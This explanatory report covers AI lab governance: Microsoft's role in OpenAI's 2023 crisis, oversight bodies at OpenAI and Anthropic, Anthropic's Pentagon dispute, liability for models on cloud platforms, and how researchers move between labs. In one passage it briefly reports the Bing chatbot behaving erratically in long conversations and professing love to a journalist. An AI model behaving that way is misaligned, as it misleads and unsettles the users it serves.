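Sam Altman's role is less certain. According to Windows Central, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended a meeting with the company's directors and did not tell them about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputes the allegations.

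Nobody has shown that the test hurt anyone, but it revealed that the board could review only what the two companies brought to it. Kokotajlo said that even after the board found out about the test, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely.

OpenAI had also advised Microsoft to slow down, warning that reducing GPT-4's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft launched the new Bing anyway in February 2023, and within days the chatbot told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. Microsoft was in more of a hurry here, but OpenAI was not always the careful partner. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, says the board learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT.

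### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including the subsidiary that Microsoft had invested in. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

OpenAI's board voted four to none to remove Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site, reports that the board relied partly on a document by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. In public, the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

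On Saturday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff. He later testified that he had not wanted them to start a separate firm or "get picked off by these recruiters", according to California Insider. Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday night, when the board appointed a different interim chief executive. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which also offered jobs to the rest of the staff.

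On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever. He testified that he had changed sides as a "Hail Mary" because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. By Wednesday 22 November, Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats.

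Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible. Without it, anyone who resigned would have risked their shares and salary, not knowing how many colleagues would follow. Even a large group of leavers would have needed months to find enough computing power. Microsoft could hire everyone at once, and it already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The directors kept their legal right to refuse, but using it might have left them governing a company with hardly any staff.

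Nadella blames the directors. He testified that he could not get a straight answer from them about the dismissal and suspected jealousy or miscommunication. "It's sort of 'amateur city' as far as I'm concerned," he said. He was defending Microsoft against Musk's lawsuit, so he had reason to play down the company's influence, but his criticism has merit because the board asked employees to accept the removal of a popular leader without telling them what he had done. Many employees were also waiting for a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

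The order of events partly supports Nadella, since the board was discussing Altman's return before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job. Pressure from staff and other investors might have been enough to bring him back. But those first talks failed, and the board gave way only after Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. The most likely explanation is that the board lost the staff's support by staying silent, and Microsoft's offer allowed the staff to act on this.

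The crisis is weaker evidence that Microsoft changed a decision about safety. TechCrunch lists the India test among the warning signs that led to the dismissal, and Sutskever's document included complaints about safety. But a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. Fortune (2024) reports that Toner and McCauley drew on their experience to argue in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

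### Bodies meant to resist investors

A month after Altman's return, OpenAI published a plan for handling severe risks. According to ETV Bharat, management would decide whether a model was safe enough, but the board could reverse the decision, and both would receive safety reports at the same time. OpenAI has since reorganised its oversight. The table compares its current oversight bodies with Anthropic's.

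| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do | Known use of its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, after Anthropic chose the first group | Elect a majority of Anthropic's directors | Has elected directors, including Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | Appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business | Has appointed directors; no publicly known removal over safety |
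| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Stop a release until the company meets its safety conditions | No publicly announced veto |

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they lose no money if a model is delayed, but they have no direct power over releases. If they thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or elect new ones, and those directors would then have to overrule or replace the executives. That might take too long if the launch were a week away. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

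OpenAI's committee can act faster. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was a member for its first few months in 2024, and his departure removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general. When the company restructured in 2025, though, most of the foundation's other directors sat on both. In November 2025, Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release. OpenAI shelved a model in 2026, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether management chose to do so or the committee forced it.

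The foundation's power to remove directors resembles the power that failed in 2023. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft now owns more of OpenAI's business than the foundation does. The foundation keeps control through special voting rights, so Microsoft cannot outvote it. But these rights do not prevent employees from leaving, and Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models and the means to run them. A future board would be stronger if it explained its reasons to staff early and had already agreed with Microsoft what would happen to a model the board considered unsafe.

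### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department tested whether a lab would give up limits on its model when a powerful customer demanded it and some investors wanted a compromise. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

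In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Defence contractors also could not use Claude in their work for the department.

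Amodei thought the military should make its own operational decisions, but that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The department thought a supplier should not decide which lawful missions its software would support. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the government, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. But on 25 September a court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly, according to ABC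 News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Anthropic's three cloud partners continued to sell Claude for work unconnected with the department. Amazon also helped its defence customers move to other models. The partners were more cautious politically. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed Anthropic with Hegseth at a meeting. Fortune (2026), citing the same reporting, says that he declined to take Anthropic's side. However, an industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon to express concern. Reuters'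 *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that other investors were meanwhile trying to calm the dispute.

Microsoft went furthest, asking the California court on 10 March to block the designation temporarily. It had a commercial motive, because it and other contractors had built products on Anthropic's models. GeekWire quotes its complaint of "substantial and wide-ranging costs and risks". Microsoft defended Anthropic more openly than Amazon did, although it had promised to invest less. A partner's reliance on a lab's models may therefore predict its support better than the size of its investment.

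Some employees of the large firms also took Anthropic's side. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes an open letter in which worker groups, including some at Amazon and Alphabet, linked Anthropic's refusal to their campaign for more openness about what their employers sell to government agencies.

None of this visibly changed Anthropic's decision. After investors intervened, it kept both limits and went to court to defend them. Private pressure may have affected its tone or its offers in negotiation, but there is no public record of that. The partners still had some influence over the outcome, because once Amazon and Microsoft stopped supplying Claude for defence work, Anthropic could not reach defence customers through them.

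### Who answers for Claude on Microsoft's cloud?

Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its platform for companies building their own AI applications. Suppose a bank uses Foundry to build an assistant that advises customers on loans, and the assistant gives some of them ruinous advice.

Anthropic tested Claude for dangerous capabilities, trained it to refuse some requests, published a system card and wrote the rules for acceptable use. But it could not test the bank's assistant, which did not exist yet. The bank chose the assistant's instructions and data, so it is best placed to find out whether the assistant misleads borrowers.

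Microsoft sits between them, and its role is the hardest to determine. In its statement to the British government, Microsoft (2023) distinguished products it designs from models it supplies for others to build on. It tests the finished system for its own products, but for supplied models it relies more on giving customers documents that describe what a model can and cannot do. It also built filters for harmful content into its OpenAI service and switched them on by default for Meta's Llama 2. But when Claude became available on Foundry in late 2025, Microsoft instructed customers in its documentation to set up content filtering themselves, so not every model on the platform came with the same filters.

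If Microsoft puts Claude into its own office software, Microsoft becomes the designer and its internal rules apply. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about "sensitive uses", such as those that could affect a person's safety or life opportunities.

The EU's AI Act divides legal responsibility in a similar way. Anthropic has duties for the model, and a company that builds a high-risk system with it has separate duties. American courts have decided few cases about who is responsible. An injured borrower might sue the bank, Microsoft and Anthropic together, and each could argue that the fault arose at another stage.

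A partner's review can still make a model safer. If Anthropic's and Microsoft's tests each miss 20% of serious faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of those faults will escape both. But if Microsoft mostly reads Anthropic's system card, it will tend to miss the same faults, and the figure will stay close to 20%. Microsoft acknowledged in 2023 that its guidance for customers on OpenAI's models built on OpenAI's own system cards. This saves work but makes the second check less independent.

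Bing shows both the value and the limits of a second review. After the joint process with OpenAI, Microsoft ran its own safety review, and its experts repeatedly attacked the chatbot before the public preview. The chatbot still behaved strangely in long conversations, but Microsoft could shorten them before most people had access because it had first released the chatbot to a limited group.

Partners may also raise concerns about a model at a higher level. In June 2026, The Information published a report headlined *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. If those concerns were about safety, Amazon was acting as a check on a lab it partly owns. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so it could have had other reasons.

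### Do investors leave room for caution?

Some critics of the AI labs argue that none of these boards, trusts and reviews can matter for long. A lab at the frontier needs enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies and investors can provide. These funders want a return, so they will prefer a lab that would always release a finished model to one that might withhold it because it is dangerous. The careful lab must then behave like its rival or fall behind, whatever its founders believe.

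The argument is plausible, but a lower return does not necessarily mean no funding. Suppose two labs are identical except that one withholds a tenth of its models and so earns 10% less. An investor could pay 10% less for its shares. The critics also need to show that the shortfall grows. If each model's earnings pay for the next, and the careful lab's budget falls by another 10% relative to its rival's each round, it will have only about 59% of its rival's budget after five rounds. Whether caution puts a lab out of business therefore depends on how often it withholds a model and how quickly its customers leave.

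OpenAI's history fits the critics' view. Its original structure was designed to limit investors, and its early agreements capped Microsoft's profits. As the company needed more money, it changed that structure in investors' favor. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and extended Microsoft's rights, which Nadella defended as a reward for the risk Microsoft had taken.

Anthropic's refusal counts against the strongest version of the argument. It gave up a contract and accepted a label that could drive away other customers, but its large backers did not withdraw. Less than two months after losing in the Washington court, it could still sell shares to the public. However, the contract was worth only about 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the refusal may have improved Anthropic's reputation.

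The long training halts and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were probably more expensive. They show that investors will tolerate some delay, at least from the market leaders and after an alarming accident, but not how investors would react if a lab stopped for a year while its rivals continued. Careful labs that failed to raise money are also hard to count, since most would never have become well known.

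Sutskever's own company is a partial exception. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Investors funded it even though it told them it would not sell products until it had built a safe superintelligence. They may have been backing his talent more than his caution, and he has not yet withheld a finished system while rivals were ready to sell similar ones.

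## How do staff move between AI firms?

Staff often move between AI firms because the leading developers all recruit from the same small group of researchers. In the data that exist, researchers have mostly moved towards Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI, while Google DeepMind has found it harder to keep its people. In 2025, Meta drew some researchers the other way by offering very large sums. That summer it also hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, even though that company's investors were willing to wait years for it to sell anything.

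### SignalFire's figures

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Anthropic still employed 80% of its recruits two years after they joined, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Anthropic recruits had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

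SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

These figures come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. SignalFire uses the same database to help the companies it invests in recruit staff, so the report also advertises the database. The database is private, so outsiders can't check the results.

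Meta's figure is the least useful of the four. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately, so the 64% covers the whole company. Meta also laid off about 21,000 people in late 2022 and 2023. Some of them had presumably joined in the period SignalFire studied, so the figure mixes people who chose to leave with people Meta dismissed. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is only two percentage points, which would be four people if Anthropic hired 200 in those years.

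The ratios partly reflect the labs' sizes. If one lab has 5,000 engineers and another has 500, and 1% of each lab's engineers move to the other in a year, 50 people go one way and five go the other. The ratio is 10 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. SignalFire itself says some of the imbalance is expected, because Google DeepMind has a larger and longer-serving team.

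A second report, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), ranks five large firms as the best at keeping engineers: Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. One reason may be that an engineer bored with Google's search engine can move to Android without changing employer. The ranking excludes the new AI labs because they are too young to have a long record.

SignalFire (2026) found that the labs' mix of staff increasingly resembles that of large technology firms, but it published no new retention figures for the labs. At six labs, 9.2% of employees worked in recruitment or human resources, a higher share than at the large firms.

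### Newer and broader data

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more recent analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company. The analysis covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, but not managers, interns or non-technical staff. It also relies on public information, so it may miss people. The table shows Zeki Data's figures for hires per departure next to SignalFire's retention figures.

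| Developer | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Researchers hired for each one who left (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64%, whole company | 3 (2025) |

Google DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. Of those who left in the year before the analysis, 39% went to the two biggest stand-alone labs (25% to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI), and 21% went to Meta, another large firm.

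Fast growth raises a company's ratio of hires to departures, even if the company is no better at keeping staff. Suppose two labs each start a year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them, so both keep 90% of their staff. If the first grows by 152%, Anthropic's average annual rate since 2022, it must hire 1,620 people, or about 16 for each one who left. If the second grows by 27%, Google DeepMind's rate, it must hire 370, or fewer than four for each one who left.

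Growth doesn't fully explain the difference between the labs, though. OpenAI's research staff grew by about 97% a year, and at that rate 5.7 hires per departure implies that it loses about 21% of its start-of-year headcount each year. The same calculation gives about 7% for Anthropic. These estimates are rough because they combine average growth since 2022 with hiring ratios for 2025, but they rank the two labs in the same order as SignalFire did.

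*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. It classes a job as AI-related if the title or description contains certain keywords. The top tenth of recruiting firms received 56% of the moves by AI workers in 2010 and 73% in 2022.

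The leading firms kept changing, however. In the United States, about 27% of the firms at the centre of the AI network left that group each year, compared with under 10% in the network for other workers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple ranked highest in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The study can't show how the labs have changed this ranking since, and it counts an AI specialist at Walmart the same as one at a frontier lab.

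### Meta, Google and Thinking Machines

Meta began recruiting for its new superintelligence group in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, according to OODA Loop. Some were reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Meta hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but most of all from OpenAI, where it reportedly hired as many as ten people (Techyes). Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an unverified online tally of press reports, counts 41 direct moves between seven leading labs up to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta. Thirteen of the moves to Meta were in June 2025, including those of all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office.

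Wired reported in August 2025 that two researchers had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Chaya Nayak, who managed Meta's generative AI products, also left for OpenAI.

In 2026 the best-known departures were from Google. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini model, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* (Roy, Love and Metz) reports that both companies confirmed his move. Two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed him. The main AlphaFold paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left the company.

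Some people who leave large firms start their own companies rather than join a rival lab. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, had already started his own company in London.

Start-ups find it hard to keep even their founders. When Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines in February 2025, she had a team of about 60 people, about 20 of them from OpenAI. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta later that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, an early employee. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of why Murati had dismissed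 Zoph. Zoph left OpenAI again within about five months.

Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said that being a founder had affected her health, and The Information reported days later that she too was rejoining OpenAI.

### Hiring a team without buying the company

A firm can also recruit much of another company's team at once through an acqui-hire, in which it hires a start-up's key staff, and often licenses its technology, without buying the whole company. US merger rules require firms to report many large purchases of voting shares or assets in advance. Hiring staff is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the start-up free to license the same technology to others, generally isn't either. An acqui-hire can therefore take effect within days, while a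 takeover may have to wait months for approval.

The table compares three large deals. The sums and most of the staff numbers come from press reports.

| Deal | Who moved | What the buyer paid for | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | About $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models | A company under new management, selling AI to businesses |
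| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff | About $2.7 billion, including a non-exclusive licence to its models | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | Alexandr Wang and a small group of staff | About $14.3 billion for 49% of the shares, with a larger supply contract rather than a licence to models | The data-labelling business and nearly all the staff |

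Microsoft made its deal with Inflection four months after OpenAI's staff had threatened to move to Microsoft together. Britain's CMA decided in September 2024 that taking on Inflection's team and know-how amounted to a merger. It cleared the deal after a first-stage investigation because Inflection had few British chatbot users and was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger. After a court ruling limited the Commission's power over small deals, the national authorities that had asked it to investigate withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the case.

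American regulators have looked into the other two kinds of deal less openly. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid a merger review. Meta's shares in Scale are reportedly non-voting, so buying them did not automatically require clearance, although regulators can still investigate such a purchase. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Bloomberg that his agency would look at whether companies were using acqui-hires to escape review.

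The CMA's decision suggests that regulators can treat the movement of staff between firms as the transfer of a business. It also shows that merger law has limits here, because a small lab with talented staff and few customers will rarely look like an important competitor.

A deal can damage the company left behind. Scale supplied training data to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. After Meta bought its stake, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to do the same. A month after the deal, Scale laid off about 14% of its employees.

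A firm that makes a deal to hire a startup's staff may not keep them. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, returned through such a deal, and left again for OpenAI less than two years later. Acqui-hires have still continued. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Nvidia took on the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani. He and Shazeer both helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

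### Pay, shares and computing power

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying. A researcher who received $8 million of shares vesting evenly over four years would own $2 million of them after one year and would give up the other $6 million by leaving then. A rival can offer to replace what she would lose, which is one reason pay offers have become so large.

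Companies make similar offers to stop people from leaving. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites Reuters reports that some OpenAI researchers earn more than $10 million a year. When Safe Superintelligence tried to recruit them, OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more.

The type of share matters as well as the amount. Google and Meta have offered grants that vest quickly, and because their shares trade publicly, researchers can sometimes sell them within months. Fast vesting helps firms recruit but leaves less unvested pay to keep staff later. A start-up's shares could eventually be worth more, but they are riskier and staff may wait years to sell them. Before Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, several accounts of the departures from Google mentioned the attraction of owning shares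 in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. That attraction has now weakened at Anthropic, and staff who become free to sell their shares will have less reason to stay.

Anthropic's record suggests that a company need not always make the highest offer to keep its staff. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Most of his staff stayed, but their shares were also rising in value, so their decision to stay is weak evidence that they cared more about the company's mission than about money. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that newer recruits are coming for the money.

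Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kahn and Goldman suggest that this disadvantages new labs such as Thinking Machines, which had raised about $2 billion but may still have struggled to get enough chips. Established developers buy chips in much larger quantities and have priority with Nvidia, and Google makes its own. But a new lab has few customers to serve, so it can devote most of its chips to research.

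Some people move because their employer's purpose has changed. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures that included rivals' money, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Some researchers had joined to do open-ended science and publish it, but DeepMind has since concentrated on improving and selling Gemini. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind was delaying some sensitive papers for six months. One former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they were joining a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Jumper had spent his last months there on coding tools, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*.

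### Non-compete clauses and trade secrets

A non-compete clause bars employees who leave a company from working for its competitors for a time. California refuses to enforce almost all such clauses against employees. Since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, a researcher in San Francisco can usually resign from one and start at another almost immediately.

British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no wider than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, reportedly uses clauses of six to twelve months for some of its researchers and pays their normal salaries while they wait, an arrangement often called garden leave. The State of AI quotes a former employee who complained to Business Insider that few companies want to recruit someone who can't start for a year. Jumper reportedly must wait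 a year before he can start at Anthropic.

Garden leave slows movement but doesn't prevent it, as the number of DeepMind researchers going to Anthropic shows. It makes the knowledge they bring less current, and a cautious person may turn down an offer rather than spend a year outside a fast-moving field. It may also distort the retention figures, because someone on garden leave may still appear on LinkedIn as a DeepMind employee. SignalFire could therefore have counted some people who had already resigned as having stayed.

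In California, companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law to protect their knowledge. These cover specific information, such as unpublished code or product plans, but not a person's general skill. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees. Axios reports that Apple accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. The allegation concerns how OpenAI conducted interviews, so the number of people it hired is little evidence by itself.

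xAI brought a trade-secret suit against OpenAI in September 2025 over several employees who had moved there. A judge dismissed the first version in February 2026 because it said too little about what OpenAI itself had done wrong, but allowed xAI to try again. Suits of this kind are hard to win when the most valuable thing a researcher takes away is a memory of which experiments failed. They may still discourage a recruit who doesn't want lawyers searching his or her laptop.

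### Where safety staff go

None of these datasets separates safety staff from other researchers. SignalFire counts employees or engineers, Zeki counts people in technical roles, and Li and colleagues count AI jobs of every kind. The datasets therefore cannot show whether safety staff leave OpenAI faster than their colleagues do, or whether Google keeps safety staff longer than Anthropic does.

Individual cases suggest a flow from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved in 2024 after publicly criticising OpenAI's priorities. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, followed in January 2026. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, treats her departure as part of a continuing pattern. But OpenAI also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead its work on preparing for severe risks. The press is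 also more likely to notice a safety researcher who leaves in protest than one who changes jobs quietly or stays.

Classifying people would be difficult even with better records. Weng led OpenAI's work on safety systems before she co-founded Thinking Machines, and she was reportedly returning to work on AI that helps improve later AI. She would count as a returning safety researcher if classified by her old OpenAI job, but might not count as safety staff at all if classified by her new one.

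Safety teams are also so small that a serious loss could go unnoticed in the totals. If a team of 30 lost ten people to a rival, it would lose a third of its members, but those ten would be only about 0.05% of the researchers in Zeki's data.

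## How does staff movement change safety culture and competition?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that OpenAI lost almost half of a group of about 30 people who worked on the long-term dangers of very capable AI in 2024. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team that May, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight more people who left. At least three of them later worked at Anthropic, where Leike also works. The departures may have made OpenAI less careful and Anthropic more careful, and they may also have helped Anthropic catch up.

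People disagree about how much OpenAI lost. Some of the remaining staff continued similar research on other teams, and other employees worked on the safety of current products. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". Researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun think fears of far more capable systems are exaggerated, which would mean the company lost little.

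OpenAI created another team, Mission Alignment, later in 2024 and had disbanded it by February 2026, according to a report by the news site Platformer cited by CNN. The team promoted OpenAI's goal that artificial general intelligence should benefit everyone. Closing it probably affected the control of models less than ending Superalignment did.

### Leaving or speaking up

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of why people leave organisations. When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Exit punishes the organisation, but those who leave first are often those who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively. One of Hirschman's examples is parents who move their children from a declining state school to a private one. The state school loses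 the parents most likely to fight for it, and may decline further.

Managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the person complaining might leave. Loyalty also helps, because it keeps people in the organisation long enough to press for change. But Hirschman also saw that people could deceive themselves about staying. If an organisation's mistakes harm everybody, its members cannot escape the harm by resigning, so they may decide that they do more good inside, and believe this more firmly as things get worse. He was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe faces the same temptation, because the catastrophe would affect her wherever she worked.

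A public resignation combines leaving a company with speaking out about it. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, but by leaving he gave up whatever influence he still had over OpenAI's launches. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his colleagues had not coordinated their departures and were "sort of individually giving up". If they had all threatened to leave on the same day, OpenAI would have had more reason to negotiate.

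Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, hoped somebody more senior would make such a threat. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes trying to get Google to hold out for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract terms and oversight arrangements. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, sent it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Turner adds on his blog, turntrout, that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to fight for limits.

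Turner believed Dean could stop the deal by threatening to resign, because Dean was so valuable. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Google made its own agreement in April. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because he would expect such a threat to have produced some binding limits in the contract. The contract is classified, so Turner is relying on press reports of its terms. Turner left on 9 June and did not join another AI company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several other employees publicly said they had resigned over the deal.

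Hassabis had defended staying close to power, telling his biographer that he wanted to help decide safety questions. Turner asks what this achieved, since Google accepted terms close to the worst he had imagined. Hassabis may have prevented something worse that outsiders could not see. But he also maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", although he had co-written the 2025 announcement of new principles that no longer ruled out weapons and surveillance. Hirschman's warning about self-deception fits Hassabis well, but it fits Dean less clearly because nobody outside Google knows what Dean said in private. Dean left in August to start a company in which Google is investing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

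### How careful people gather in one firm

Hirschman explains what a firm loses when its critics leave. *The People Make the Place* (1987), by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, explains why the people who remain become more alike. People apply to organisations whose goals appeal to them, organisations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who don't fit tend to leave. The founder's goals start this process by attracting the first recruits. Schneider thought the resulting mix of people largely determines how an organisation behaves. He also warned that an organisation of similar people may fail to notice when it needs to change.

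Suppose this sorting happens between two firms, A and B, which each have 1,000 staff, including 300 who put safety first. If 100 of A's 300 move to B and 100 of B's other staff move to A, the share who put safety first falls to 20% at A and rises to 40% at B. Across the two firms, it stays at 30%.

If only the leading firm's model could cause a disaster, the exchange makes a disaster less likely when B leads and more likely when A leads. The size of the change depends on who can stop a release. The table assumes that each firm picks its reviewers at random from its staff and that only reviewers who put safety first vote to stop a dangerous model.

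| Who can stop the release | Chance at each firm before | Chance at A after | Chance at B after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Any one of five reviewers | 83% | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| A majority of five reviewers | 16% | 6% | 32% | 19% |

If a single objection is enough, the two firms do better on average when careful people are spread evenly between them. B already had a good chance of having a careful person, so gaining more helps B less than losing them hurts A. If a majority has to object, the firms do better on average when careful people are concentrated in one of them. If the chief executive decides alone, the exchange makes no difference.

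The averages can mislead if both firms have dangerous models and either could cause the disaster, because preventing it then requires both to stop. With one reviewer at each firm, the chance that both stop falls from 9% (0.3 × 0.3) to 8% (0.2 × 0.4) when careful people move from one firm to the other. It also falls under the other two rules.

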